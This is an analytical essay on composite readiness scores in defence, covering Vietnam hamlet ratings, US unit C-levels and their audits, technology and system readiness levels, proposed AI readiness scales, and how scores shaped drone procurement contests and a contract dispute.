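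The components of the hamlet ratings did not behave like measures of a single thing. RAND's *Item Analysis of the HES (Hamlet Evaluation System)* found two main factors, security and development, which accounted for about 95% of the variation the items had in common. A single grade could therefore rise because a hamlet had a new school, even if the Viet Cong still came at night. Two grades would have reported security and development separately.

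The system was already highly controversial during the war (Feichtinger 2022, *Computing Counterinsurgency*). According to Hunt's *New Directions*, President Nixon's White House thought its findings vague and ambiguous, and realised that official claims based on the scores met with scepticism. CNA, an American defence research organisation, considers the system and McNamara's two other main ways of assessing the war highly unreliable measures of progress. It also criticises their quantitative emphasis for excluding qualitative judgment. I think this second criticism fits the counts of enemy dead better than the hamlet grades, which were largely advisers' judgments turned into letters and numbers.

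*The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (Kalyvas and Kocher, 2009) later used the same data more successfully, to study the killing of civilians. It found that the killing depended on how much control each side had over the territory, as existing theories predicted. This is evidence that the ratings of control are valid, though it would be stronger if the data on killings and on control came from separate sources. The result supports using the ratings to find patterns across thousands of hamlets, where many individual errors cancel out, but not to make decisions about a single hamlet. Pool and colleagues had similarly warned in 1968 that some indicators were too unreliable for judging individual hamlets.

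### How a unit gets its C-level

The US readiness rating treats weak components more strictly than the hamlet average did. Herrera (2020) explains the calculation in *The Fundamentals of Military Readiness*, written for the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. A unit first receives a level from 1 (best) to 4 in each of four areas.

| Area | Basis of the level |
|---|---|
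| Personnel (P) | People available to deploy, those who are also qualified for their posts, and senior people, each as a share of the number the unit is authorised to have |
| Equipment supply (S) | Critical items, such as an armoured unit's tanks, and other essential items that the unit has or can get within 72 hours, as shares of the authorised numbers |
| Equipment condition (R) | Share of each critical item, and of other designated equipment, that is in full working order |
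| Training (T) | The commander's judgment of how well the unit performs its essential tasks |

In each of the first three areas, the worst measure determines the level, so a unit rated 1, 1 and 2 on the three personnel measures is P-2. The commander has little discretion over the personnel level but much more over the training level.

For training, the commander judges the unit trained (T), in need of practice (P) or untrained (U) on each essential task. These count 3, 2 and 1 points, and the unit's percentage is its total divided by the most it could have scored. In Herrera's example, a unit has five tasks with the ratings T, P, T, U and P:

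(3 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 2) / (5 × 3) = 11/15 = 73.3%

That percentage would normally give T-2, but the unit gets T-3 because one task is untrained. A second unit with one T and four Ps would also score 11/15 but get T-2, so you can't distinguish the two units by points alone. The percentage is also easy to misread, because a unit untrained on all five tasks would still score 5/15, or 33.3%.

The C-level is the worst of the four area levels. A unit with P-1, S-1, R-1 and T-3 is therefore C-3, although its average is 1.5. As with any minimum rule, a unit rated 3 in every area is also C-3, though its problems would presumably take much longer to fix. The commander may raise or lower the C-level using professional judgment.

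| C-level | Official meaning, in brief |
|---|---|
| C-1 | Has the resources and training for all the wartime missions it is designed for |
| C-2 | Has them for most of those missions |
| C-3 | Has them for many parts of those missions, but not all |
| C-4 | Needs more resources or training, but may have to carry out parts of its missions with what it has |
| C-5 | Is undergoing directed changes and is not prepared for its wartime missions |

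The full definitions go beyond what the components measure. A C-1 rating, for example, means that the state of a unit's resources and training will not increase the vulnerability of its people and equipment. That is a prediction about combat, based on counts of people and equipment and on a commander's opinion of the unit's training. In Kane's terms, the weak point is extrapolation. The evidence behind the training level also varies, because some units train more often than others or have better ranges. The commander of a unit just back from operations may be able to judge its training level more accurately.

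The formula leaves out morale, discipline and some aspects of leadership. Herrera notes that people usually consider these important to readiness, and that commanders may take them into account when they change a rating. Such a change may therefore reflect a part of readiness that the components miss, but it may equally reflect wishful thinking.

### Ready for what?

A C-level rates a unit against the wartime missions it was designed for, but the unit may be sent to do something else. An artillery battalion rated C-1 might be badly prepared to guard convoys. DoD defines readiness as the ability to fight and to meet the demands of "assigned missions", so a score based only on designed missions leaves out part of the construct. Herrera adds that Congress often uses reported readiness levels as a key input when deciding how much money defence needs.

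In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1999, Congress told DoD to measure, in an "objective, accurate, and timely manner", whether the armed forces could carry out the national strategy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found problems with the existing rating system. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2009) lists incomplete and imprecise data, and a tendency to focus on people, equipment and other resources instead of broader capabilities.

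DoD responded in 2002 by setting up the Defense Readiness Reporting System. It collects the resource data behind the C-levels, and commanders also use it to report whether their units can perform particular tasks and missions. Under guidance from 2004, "Yes" means the unit can do so to the required standard, and this rating should reflect performance in training or operations. "Qualified Yes" means the unit has not demonstrated this, but the commander believes it could succeed under most conditions. "No" means the unit cannot currently do so.

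The new measures are closer to what a decision maker wants to know, but they give cruder answers. A commander can calculate the share of tanks in working order, and another officer can check the result. But as Herrera points out, no formula turns a commander's ratings of separate tasks into a rating for the mission. The commander decides that rating and has to support it with evidence that higher headquarters can see. GAO concluded in 2009 that the new measures were less objective and precise than the old ones, and no more timely. In trying to represent readiness more fully, DoD had given up some of the reliability that Congress also wanted.

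In 2003, GAO recommended that DoD write an implementation plan for the system, but DoD disagreed. By 2009, DoD had committed about $96.5 million to the project and had moved the date for full capability from 2007 to 2014. GAO blamed changing requirements, inadequate testing and weak oversight. DoD disagreed with five of GAO's eight new recommendations, saying it was already acting on them. GAO's audit, like the hamlet study, did not test validity, because it did not examine whether the readiness data reflected what units could do.

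### The 2011 audit

The Army and the Marine Corps tightened their rules in 2010 to require units to support their ratings for assigned missions with personnel and equipment figures. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2011) found that the change had generally made the information more objective, but that units applied the rules inconsistently.

Timeliness was the easiest requirement to check. Between May 2010 and January 2011, Marine Corps units submitted 2,838 reports, and 1,395 of them (49%) were late. More than half of the late reports were only one to four days overdue, but 80 were more than 30 days overdue. Timing was also a problem in the Army, where one unit prepared its January report, due on the 15th, in mid-December so that its headquarters could include the data in a report of its own.

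Units also gave different meanings to the same terms. Marine Corps headquarters officials told GAO that a "Qualified" rating meant a unit had trained for a mission but had not yet been certified. Some units thought it meant they had not trained for the mission but should be able to do it. In the Army, some units reported the number of people they actually had, while others reported the number in an official document even when the two differed.

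Each unit now had two ratings for its missions, and the Marine Corps required them to correspond. A unit at C-1 or C-2 had to report Yes or Qualified Yes, and a unit at C-3 or worse had to report No. Between 24% and 33% of units broke this rule in any given month. Marine Corps officials thought this was partly due to misunderstandings among commanders, and GAO wanted better controls. Better controls would make the ratings more consistent, but perhaps not more informative. If every commander obeyed the rule, the two ratings would agree whether or not they were accurate, so neither could be used to check the other. A unit capable of many parts of its mission would also have to report No.

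The Army's rule keeps more information. It treats a report of both C-4 and Yes as illogical but allows it if the commander explains why the shortages do not prevent the unit from doing its job. GAO reviewed a sample of such reports and found that some commanders had given no explanation.

GAO's most serious finding concerned Army units that had recently returned from deployment. For about six months of a typical three-year cycle, the Army told these units to report C-5 whatever their actual condition, so that leaders could see which units were in this phase. The reporting software accepted C-5 only if one of the four areas was also rated 5, so the Army told the units to enter 5 for training. Their training rating then showed where they were in the cycle instead of how well trained they were. If a flood or a new crisis came, nobody could tell from these two ratings which of the units still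 had useful capability. DoD rejected GAO's recommendation to mark returning units in some other way, saying leaders had other readiness data. GAO replied that those data did not show enough.

### The 2016 operational test

By 2016, DoD had a reporting system that worked well as software. *Defense Readiness Reporting System*, by DoD's testing office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), describes the test results. Testers found significant faults in May and June 2015, so DOT&E extended the test until October to allow time for repairs. After that, users reached the mission readiness display in 20 seconds on average, against a requirement of 5 minutes. The system was available 99.9% of the time, and users rated it fairly easy to use. DOT&E judged the system operationally effective, and it replaced the older one on 1 March 2016.

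"Effective" here meant that units could enter their data and users across DoD could see the resulting assessments, not that a unit at C-1 would fight better than one at C-3. DOT&E warned that the information was only as objective, accurate and timely as what the services supplied. A dashboard can therefore pass an operational test without any evidence that its scores are valid.

DOT&E checked whether the services' ratings followed the common rules. Air Force ratings followed them in all four areas. The Marine Corps also followed the rules, but its units had to copy data by hand between systems, which added work and chances for mistakes. The Army based its equipment condition ratings on the previous month's figures, a problem DOT&E expected new logistics software to correct. An R-2 rating could therefore describe this month's vehicles in one service and last month's in another.

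### Mission-capable rates

Even a simple percentage for equipment condition, seemingly the most factual of the four areas, depends on what counts as working and which machines are included. An aircraft is usually called mission capable if it can perform at least one of its missions, and fully mission capable if it can perform all of them. In a hypothetical fleet of 100 aircraft, 20 are in depots for major repairs and 80 are with their units. Of those 80, 60 can perform at least one mission and 44 can perform all of them.

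| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mission capable, as a share of aircraft with units | 60/80 | 75% |
| Fully mission capable, as a share of aircraft with units | 44/80 | 55% |
| Mission capable, as a share of the whole fleet | 60/100 | 60% |

Each figure is correct, but each measures something different. A squadron commander may care most about the first two, while someone deciding how many aircraft to buy also needs the third. Two services with fleets in identical condition could report 75% and 60% if they used different measures.

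Herrera describes the R-level as based on equipment that is fully mission capable, so the readiness rating uses the stricter standard. Herrera lists mission-capable rates and aircraft availability rates as separate measures that inform military and congressional leaders. Herrera suggests that common measures with common definitions would allow more accurate comparisons between the services. The need to choose a standard would remain, because a service whose transport aircraft fly one kind of mission may reasonably want a different standard from one whose fighters fly five.

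### When commanders change the rating

The Navy's ratings departed furthest from the common rules. DOT&E compared 33 levels in the reporting system with the objective scores calculated by the Navy's own software, and only 10 (30%) were consistent, mainly because commanders had raised the levels. With only 33 levels, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 17% to 47%, even if they were a random sample. At the top of that range, most of the Navy's levels would still have been inconsistent with the calculated scores.

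DOT&E acknowledged that a commander might have more current knowledge than the system. A ship's calculated level may reflect a radar fault that the crew repaired yesterday, or a shortage of technicians that matters little because the remaining ones are unusually good. Commanders also know about morale and leadership, which the formula omits. On this view, the mismatch between commanders' ratings and the calculated levels suggests that the commanders were doing their job.

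The changes were mainly upgrades, which is one reason for doubt. Commanders with better knowledge should sometimes lower a rating, for example because of a fault not yet recorded in the database. But a tendency to upgrade does not prove inflation, because the formula may be too pessimistic. When a rating depends on the worst of several measures, and each contains some random error, the worst will often be one whose error is unfavourable. An honest commander would then raise levels more often than lower them. Commanders may also have their own reasons to report good news, and a list of upgrades is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

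DOT&E thought some upgrades departed from the objective criteria, and it advised the Navy to reduce the need for them and to give commanders clearer guidance. Doing so would make the levels more reliable, but whether it would make them more valid depends on what the commanders knew. The Navy could test this by putting ships with the same calculated level, some upgraded and some not, through the same exercise, with graders who had seen neither rating. If the upgraded ships did better, the commanders' judgment would be adding information the formula lacked, and removing it would make the rating worse.

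## Can technology readiness levels be combined into one index?

A C-level rates a unit that already exists. A buyer of new equipment has to judge at an earlier stage whether the technology inside it is developed enough to rely on. Defence officials and engineers usually describe this with technology readiness levels (TRLs), an ordinal scale of nine steps. Each TRL describes one technology, but the buyer wants to know how ready the whole system is, and engineers have tried for years to derive that from the TRLs of its technologies.

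### The nine levels

NASA, the US space agency, developed the scale in the 1970s because its researchers and mission planners had different ideas of what proved a technology ready. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) reports that the scale first appeared in print in 1989 with seven levels, and that NASA published a nine-level version in 1995. DoD began requiring it in all new procurement programmes in 2001.

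| TRL | What engineers have shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principles |
| 2 | A concept or application |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical functions |
| 4 | Components working in a laboratory |
| 5 | Components working in a relevant environment |
| 6 | A model or prototype working in a relevant environment |
| 7 | A prototype working in an operational environment |
| 8 | The finished system passing its qualification tests |
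| 9 | The finished system succeeding in real missions |

A relevant environment simulates the important conditions of use, and an operational environment is where the system would really be used. The software that finds vehicles in drone video would be at level 4 when its parts work together on stored video, at level 6 when a prototype works on a realistic test range, and at level 7 when one works for a unit in the field.

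DoD set target levels for its main approval points, called milestones. As Olechowski and colleagues describe the guidance, technologies should reach level 4 by milestone A, when technology development begins, level 6 by milestone B, when development of the full system begins, and level 7 by milestone C, when production begins. According to 2009 DoD guidance quoted in *The TRA Tool* (Popovich, 2025), the law behind the milestone B target required an official to certify that the technology had been demonstrated in a relevant environment before approving that milestone for a major programme. Officials could waive a target if the programme manager had a plan for reducing the risk.

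Some evidence suggests that mature technology helps a programme. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 DoD programmes. Those with technologies at level 7 or higher when system development began finished almost on time and on budget. In the others, development costs grew by 32% on average and the schedule slipped by 20 months. These results concern cost and delay, not failures in use, and the programmes with mature technology may have been easier to begin with. Another study they cite found no significant correlation between carrying out a formal readiness assessment and system quality or programme performance.

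A technology readiness level records the most realistic setting in which a technology has worked, but not how well it worked there or how hard the next level will be to reach. A technology can also fall to a lower level. Under NASA's guidance, it keeps level 9 only if an identical unit is used in an identical configuration and environment. If engineers put the same unit into a different configuration, it drops to level 5.

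### What users of the scale report

Olechowski and colleagues interviewed 19 people at seven organisations, including NASA, the defence company Raytheon, BP and Google, and identified 15 difficulties with the scale. Some concern how people assign the levels. An engineering manager at the machinery maker John Deere told them that whoever favours a technology "will interpret the TRL higher than everybody else". At the aircraft maker Bombardier, reviewers who had all read the same definition disagreed about whether it required a physical test or only a simulation. The component scores may therefore be unreliable even before anyone combines them.

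Users worry more about the system as a whole. In *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users*, Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues (2016) repeatedly showed people five of the 15 difficulties and asked which was the most critical and which the least. Integration of components ranked first among the 113 people who completed the exercise, followed by the maturity of the interfaces between components, changes to a proven system or its environment, and the lack of an overall measure of maturity. The survey went mainly to members of a professional society for systems engineers, who may notice such problems more than other engineers.

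Many organisations lack an overall measure, so they give a system the level of its least mature component, a rule they call the weakest link. It has the same strengths and faults as the C-level's worst-area rule. A Raytheon director liked that it drew managers' attention to low levels. But a BP manager described a blowout preventer, the device that seals an oil well in an emergency, that fell to level 3 because of some new valves. The rule had correctly found the least mature part, but managers took this for a serious problem, even though a test in a pressure chamber would have brought the valves up to level 5 quickly and with little effort.

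### Why averaging levels fails

Averaging the levels is the obvious alternative, but the resulting ranking can depend on how the levels are numbered. Suppose one system has technologies at levels 9 and 5, and another has technologies at 7 and 6. The first has the higher average, 7 against 6.5. Since only the order of the levels has meaning, an engineer could relabel levels 5, 6, 7 and 9 as 1, 5, 7 and 9 without losing any information. The first system would then have the lower average, 5 against 6.

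| | Levels | Average | After relabelling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 9 and 5 | 7 | 9 and 1 | 5 |
| Second system | 7 and 6 | 6.5 | 7 and 5 | 6 |

The first system has the higher average with the usual labels and the lower average with the new ones, although neither system has changed. The weakest-link rule ranks the second system higher with both sets of labels. The error also matters in practice, because the first system's average of 7 matches DoD's target for starting production, while one of its technologies has not reached the target for starting full development.

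Averaging technology readiness levels would make sense if each step represented the same amount of something that matters, such as remaining work or risk, but DoD's 2009 handbook states that the levels do not indicate how difficult the next one will be to achieve. The levels of different technologies are also not repeated readings of one property, since a camera may be mature while the software that interprets its pictures is not.

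### The system readiness level

Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and other engineers at the Stevens Institute of Technology thought that the lack of any measure of how well technologies work together was a more basic problem than how to combine the levels. A system can fail because its parts do not work together, even if each part works by itself. Their paper *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition* (2009) gives the example of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, which was lost partly because two separately assessed technologies used different units. *System Readiness Level Update* (2009), a set of briefing slides, makes the stronger claim that most complex systems fail where their parts connect.

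Sauser and colleagues therefore also rated the connections, on a nine-step scale of integration readiness levels (IRLs). At level 1, engineers have identified an interface between two technologies. At level 7, they have verified that the connection meets its requirements, and at level 9 it has succeeded in real missions. When some of the same researchers applied this scale to the Mars orbiter and three other troubled space projects, they found weak connections that other measures of integration had not revealed. This is evidence for rating connections, but not for combining the ratings. It is weaker evidence than a correct forecast would be, because the researchers already knew what had gone wrong.

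The system readiness level (SRL) combines them as follows:

1. Divide every TRL and IRL by 9, so that they run up to 1. Two technologies with no planned connection get an IRL of 0, and each technology's connection to itself counts as 1.
2. For each technology, multiply the TRL of every technology in the system by its connection to this one, and add the results.
3. Divide that sum by the number of connections the technology has, including the one to itself. This gives the technology's own score.
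4. Average the technologies' scores.

In symbols, if tⱼ is the rescaled TRL of technology j, cᵢⱼ its rescaled connection to technology i, and mᵢ the number of technology i's connections, then:

sᵢ = (cᵢ₁t₁ + cᵢ₂t₂ + … + cᵢₙtₙ) / mᵢ

SRL = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Sauser and colleagues then use the score to assign the system to a phase of the acquisition process. Scores of 0.40 to 0.59 correspond to technology development, 0.60 to 0.79 to system development and demonstration, and 0.80 to 0.89 to production. They derived these ranges by varying the levels in sample systems, not by checking which real programmes had succeeded.

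The same index can indicate different phases of acquisition, depending on the cut-offs. A worked example in the 2009 paper, with made-up levels for a Navy system of 20 technologies, gives an index of 0.76, which falls in system development and demonstration under that paper's cut-offs. *System Maturity Indices for Decision Support in the Defense Acquisition Process*, a set of slides by Sauser and Ramirez-Marquez, includes two tables of cut-offs. One agrees with the 2009 paper, but the other would put 0.76 in production.

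### Kujawski's test case

Kujawski (2010), in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, criticized the index using an example from its inventors' own slides. Technology 1 is at level 9, and technologies 2 and 3 are at level 6. The connection between technologies 1 and 2 is at level 1, and the one between 2 and 3 is at level 7. Technologies 1 and 3 are not connected. Kujawski added a perfect connection between them, at level 9, and recalculated the index.

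| | Without the new connection | With the new connection |
|---|---|---|
| Technology 1 | (1 + 0.11 × 0.67) / 2 = 0.54 | (1 + 0.11 × 0.67 + 1 × 0.67) / 3 = 0.58 |
| Technology 2 | (0.11 × 1 + 0.67 + 0.78 × 0.67) / 3 = 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Technology 3 | (0.78 × 0.67 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.59 | (1 × 1 + 0.78 × 0.67 + 0.67) / 3 = 0.73 |
| SRL | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Lowest TRL and lowest IRL | (6, 1) | (6, 1) |

The index has risen even though nobody has improved any of the three technologies or repaired the bad connection. The score for technology 3 now exceeds the technology's own maturity, which is 0.67 on the same scale, because the formula averages in the perfect score of technology 1. If technology 3 then advanced to level 7, the index would reach 0.61 and the system would enter the next phase with the connection between technologies 1 and 2 still at level 1.

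The last row of the table gives the alternative Kujawski preferred, which pairs the lowest technology level with the lowest connection level. It stays at (6, 1), so the manager can see at once that at least one connection has barely begun. Like any minimum, the pair doesn't show progress elsewhere. Kujawski also suggested counting the technologies and connections at each level, which keeps more of the information and needs no other arithmetic. Kujawski acknowledged that neither summary estimates the cost or time needed to reach the next stage.

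This example breaks the inventors' rule that a connection reaches level 9 only when the technologies it joins are at level 9 too, because technology 3 is at level 6. The Navy example breaks the same rule by giving a 9 to a connection between two technologies at level 6. The problem also remains if the new connection is only at level 8. The index then rises to 0.56 and the score for technology 3 to 0.69, which is still above that technology's own maturity.

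Another possible defence is that the new connection creates a different system, and Sauser and colleagues warned that their index cannot fairly compare two different systems. They likened it to a student's grade average, since a 3.2 in physics is hard to compare with a 3.8 in biology. But they also recommended the index for evaluating alternative architectures, which is what Kujawski did. The warning matters even more to a procurement officer, who would mostly want such an index for comparing rival products.

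Sauser and colleagues also advised managers to examine each technology's score rather than rely on the single number. In the Navy example, one technology at level 9 scores only 0.58 because both of its connections are at level 5. This is a partial defence of the index, since in Kujawski's example too, technology 2 has the lowest score, 0.43, which might lead a careful manager to the bad connection. However, the original list of levels shows that connection more directly.

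### The reply, and attempts at repair

Sauser replied to Kujawski by email in September 2010. In the excerpts Kujawski published, Sauser wrote that there were counterarguments and that the index "has been working well with all of our customers and stakeholders". Sauser offered to put Kujawski in touch with these users, but Kujawski says the contact details never came.

Users' satisfaction with the index is weak evidence of its validity, because they may have benefited from having to list and rate every connection in their systems, which they could do without calculating an index. Some users also rejected it. Engineers at John Deere told Olechowski and colleagues that they had tried the index on a project and given it up because the mathematics "didn't work". Sauser and colleagues themselves conceded in 2009 that such measures were being developed faster than they were being validated.

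Kujawski (2013) made the argument in an engineering journal paper, *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*. Kujawski calls matrix operations on ordinal levels meaningless and recommends that programmes assess their technical, cost and schedule risks quantitatively instead. Kujawski also concedes that the simpler summaries, though valid, are of limited use.

Other engineers tried to repair the formula. McConkie, Mazzuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Mathematical properties of System Readiness Levels*, listed four properties that a good formula should have and found that tropical algebra has them. Tropical algebra replaces multiplication with ordinary addition, and addition with choosing the larger or smaller of two numbers. In a dissertation, *A System Engineering Approach to Mathematical Properties of System Readiness Level*, McConkie defends the change on the grounds that adding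 ordinal numbers is more meaningful than multiplying them. But adding them has the same flaw as averaging, because the sums 9 + 5 and 7 + 6 change order under the relabelling above. Of the two operations, only choosing the larger or smaller number is valid on an ordinal scale.

In *Application of System and Integration Readiness Levels*, Ross (2016), of the Air Force Research Laboratory, addressed Kujawski's complaint that maturity in one part could hide immaturity in another. Ross proposed that the index should never exceed the TRL, for either a component or the system. Ross's formula multiplies each technology's level by its average connection level and by a manufacturing level, with each expressed as a fraction of the target for that stage of research. This ties a component's score to its own maturity, but the formula still multiplies and averages ordinal levels, and a good connection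 can partly offset a bad one.

Jimenez and Mavris propose a more cautious approach that avoids the arithmetic. As Olechowski and colleagues report it, this approach treats integration as part of a technology's readiness and includes it in the description of each level. A technology would then be unable to reach a high level without working connections.

The original index is still in use. In 2025, Popovich, an engineer at the defence company Northrop Grumman, presented a tool that calculates it automatically from a computer model of a spacecraft, and noted that the definitions of its levels "don't always match the math". The 2009 cut-offs have a similar problem. Two technologies at level 6 with a connection at level 6 score 0.56, which places them in the technology development phase, although DoD treated level 6 as sufficient to leave that phase.

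### Readiness scales for AI

AI weakens the link between a successful demonstration and later performance. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that a model might reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike those in its training data. They propose that military AI systems should also meet a minimum standard on each of five criteria:

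- Alignment: the system behaves as its commanders intend and stays within law and the rules of engagement.
- Justified confidence: tests in varied and hostile conditions give good reason to rely on it.
- Governance: somebody is accountable for the system, tracks its versions and monitors it in service.
- Data readiness: the training and test data represent the mission.
- Human readiness: operators know how to use the system and when to doubt it.

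Because each criterion is a separate gate, excellent data cannot make up for untrained operators. But Browne and Bailey leave most of the actual standards for later work, and they would let an urgently needed system into service with one criterion only partly met if commanders knew about the shortfall. They also suggest a dashboard of figures such as the number of test cases passed, the share of required data collected and the hours of training completed. These figures are easy to count but mostly measure effort. A system for finding vehicles could pass ten thousand test cases that all show vehicles at noon and still fail at night.

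In *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) argue that an ordinary TRL assumes a human controller, whose values and understanding of context an autonomous system lacks. Their scale for autonomous spacecraft rates readiness and trust separately, so its users don't have to decide how much technical maturity would make up for a given loss of trust.

An earlier scale by Lavin and colleagues, the Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels, focuses on the development process. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) describes it as having ten levels, from 0 to 9, with a multidisciplinary review before a project moves up. A project can also return to an earlier level, which Lavin and colleagues call a switchback. A system's level is the lowest level among its essential parts.

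Vasquez and colleagues combine this scale with two others into a single nine-level one. The setting in which a system has worked determines its provisional level. Known gaps in six areas, such as data quality or the legal right to use the data, then cap that level, and the lowest cap applies. Taking the lowest cap is valid on an ordinal scale. But Vasquez and colleagues designed the method to work from a written description alone, and only explicit evidence of a gap lowers the level. A vendor who admitted to doubtful data rights could therefore be rated below one who didn't mention them. A buyer would do better to treat missing information as a gap until the vendor supplies it.

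The abbreviation AIRL refers to two different scales, the "AI Readiness Level" proposed by Browne and other colleagues and a later scale by Vasquez and colleagues. A supplier that quotes "AIRL 6" in an offer therefore has to specify which scale it is using.

### Do higher levels mean fewer failures?

The evidence for these AI scales is mostly argument. Browne and Bailey reason from known weaknesses of AI and do not report testing their criteria. Hobbs and colleagues drew on other readiness scales and on research into trust between people and machines. In earlier case studies, Browne and others found that commercial systems at TRL 9 could score as low as 1 on the AI scale. This shows that the two scales measure different things, but it doesn't show which better predicts failure.

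Vasquez and colleagues had language models assign technology readiness levels to graduate theses, and compared a single model with a panel of models that each judged one aspect. They found that the panel avoided the inflated levels that single models gave. This is useful evidence about how consistently the scale can be applied, but a thesis has no service record, so the test could not show whether systems at higher levels fail less often. To find that out, a study would have to follow systems rated at different levels through comparable use and count their failures.

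Consistency is hard to achieve even with ordinary TRLs. Vasquez and colleagues cite an earlier AI assistant that estimated the TRLs of eight real prototypes. It matched the experts on four and came within one level on three more. Although one level is a small error on a nine-level scale, it can decide whether a technology passes or fails at milestone B.

### When the model or the mission changes

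Suppose the vehicle finder reached level 9 through a year of successful use in the desert. The vendor then retrains it on winter images, and the army sends it to a forest. Under NASA's rule for hardware, the product would lose level 9 because neither it nor its environment is identical to before. Retraining is arguably a bigger change than moving a unit to a new configuration, because it can alter every parameter of the model while the product's name and screen stay the same. But if the vendor retrained every month, a strict rule would keep the product permanently below level 9, however well it worked, while a lax rule would credit each new version with the previous version's record.

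The AI scales partly address this problem. Browne and Bailey recognise that a system can be ready when it enters service and "un-ready" later. They want programmes to track versions, monitor performance and reassess the system after a new kind of failure, but they do not specify how much retraining would invalidate an earlier assessment. Vasquez and colleagues reserve level 9 for systems whose operators monitor changes in data and performance and have a defined process for retraining or feedback. A system in service without monitoring stays at level 8. This gives vendors a reason to watch for deterioration, but a good monitoring plan is not evidence that the next version works.

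Vasquez and colleagues offer a more definite rule for a change of mission, which is to judge the evidence against the scope the vendor claims. A product might deserve a 9 if the vendor claims only that it finds vehicles in the desert by day, but the same desert record supports a lower level if the vendor claims that it finds vehicles anywhere. The level therefore means little to the officer unless it comes with the model version and the conditions in which that version worked.

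## How does an untested score come to steer a purchase?

Composite scores have decided purchases closely related to defence AI, and they affect how DoD approves, tracks and funds its programmes. No published record shows an overall score for an AI system deciding a defence AI contract. A score usually gains influence in stages. Researchers devise a metric, a programme office pilots it, and somebody sets a threshold for approval. The score or rank then becomes a term of a contract. Later it appears on a dashboard, and an official cites it in an argument about money. Each stage has happened to some score, but no public record shows one score going through all of them, so the complete route is an inference from separate cases.

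### From a research metric to an order

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for DoD, runs a contest for systems that help medics sort casualties by urgency. Teams earn points under published rules. In June 2026, DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) switched the contest's minimum benchmarks from points to accuracy. The points now include an evacuation bonus, and a minimum based on points might have let a team offset poor accuracy with points earned elsewhere. It is unclear whether a high place in the contest will lead to a purchase.

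DoD's Drone Dominance Program explicitly ties orders for cheap one-way attack drones to scores from contests called Gauntlets. In the first, held at Fort Benning, Georgia, in early 2026, about 60 military operators flew roughly 800 sorties with drones from 25 companies, according to Zoldi's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* reports that each company got a score from 0 to 100, based on long-distance strike, urban strike, the operators' evaluations and estimated production capacity. The top 11 received orders. The score rated whole drones, not their software, but many of the successful attack runs used some form of automated guidance in the final approach, which makes this the closest public case to an AI purchase decided by a composite score.

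The British company Skycutter won with 99.3 points, and the Californian company Neros came second with 87.5, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026). DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026) reports that Skycutter came first in long-distance strike but second in urban strike and third in the operators' evaluations. With a total so close to 100, Skycutter must have trailed narrowly in both, or the formula must have given the gaps little weight.

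The formula mattered more to companies near the cut-off. One that ranked seventh in long-distance strike got no order, nor did five that ranked between fourth and ninth in urban strike. An officer who needed drones for fighting inside buildings might have preferred some of those five to some of the 11 winners.

Officials called the ranking a "snapshot" of how the invited companies had performed in missions designed by troops, and "not a statement about the best drones in the industry". But the size of each order also depended on rank. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports orders of between 1,500 and 3,000 drones per company.

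Travis Metz, who led the programme, said that the operators' answers to one question, "Would you take this drone to battle?", correlated with every other data point. The operators may have been able to recognise a good drone, or a general impression may have influenced all their answers, since they answered a whole set of questions after each mission. A correlation with measured results, such as hits on the target, is better evidence that the score was valid than a correlation with the operators' other opinions. Metz also acknowledged that the weather and differences between operators had added noise.

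Deliveries offer a rough check on the production component. The companies were supposed to deliver everything within four and a half months, but by 25 August 2026, after more than five months, they had delivered 13,440 of 22,320 drones, or 60%. The three companies that had finished were ranked second, sixth and seventh. Roblin thinks the likely cause was an industry-wide shortage of permitted components, which an assessment of individual companies could easily miss. The comparison also disadvantages higher-ranked companies, because they had larger orders to fill.

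For the second Gauntlet, DoD replaced the overall ranking with two, one for deep strike and one for close-quarters battle. Metz had admitted that it made little sense to ask a large, heavily loaded drone to fly into a room. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that Neros won the close-quarters ranking and came third in deep strike. Skycutter came fourth in deep strike and missed the close-quarters list. Separate rankings can show a buyer how a company's performance differs by mission. These results don't prove that Skycutter's earlier score of 99.3 was wrong, because the missions, the rivals and perhaps the drones had changed. DoD planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the listed companies, twice as many as it had planned after the first round.

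The use of scores as approval thresholds is also on record, in the technology readiness levels that DoD set as targets for its milestones.

### What procurement rules allow

In an ordinary competition, US officials may score the offers, but they have to justify their choice in other terms. A dispute over an Air Force order in 2022 shows how far they can rely on scores. The order was for training, operations and administrative services, not AI. GAO's *R&K Enterprise Solutions, Inc* (2022) describes how evaluators gave each offer 5, 4, 3 or 0 points on each of six criteria, and a published formula turned these into a weighted total.

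| | Weighted total | Price |
|---|---|---|
| CETA | 443.33 | $139,961,150 |
| R&K | 382.5 | $112,053,150 |

The evaluation board recommended CETA, writing that the government could get "14.7% more value in technical superiority" for 22.1% more money. The board seems to have calculated each percentage by dividing the difference between the two offers by their average. The more usual method is to divide by the competing offer's figure, which gives CETA 15.9% more points at a 24.9% higher price.

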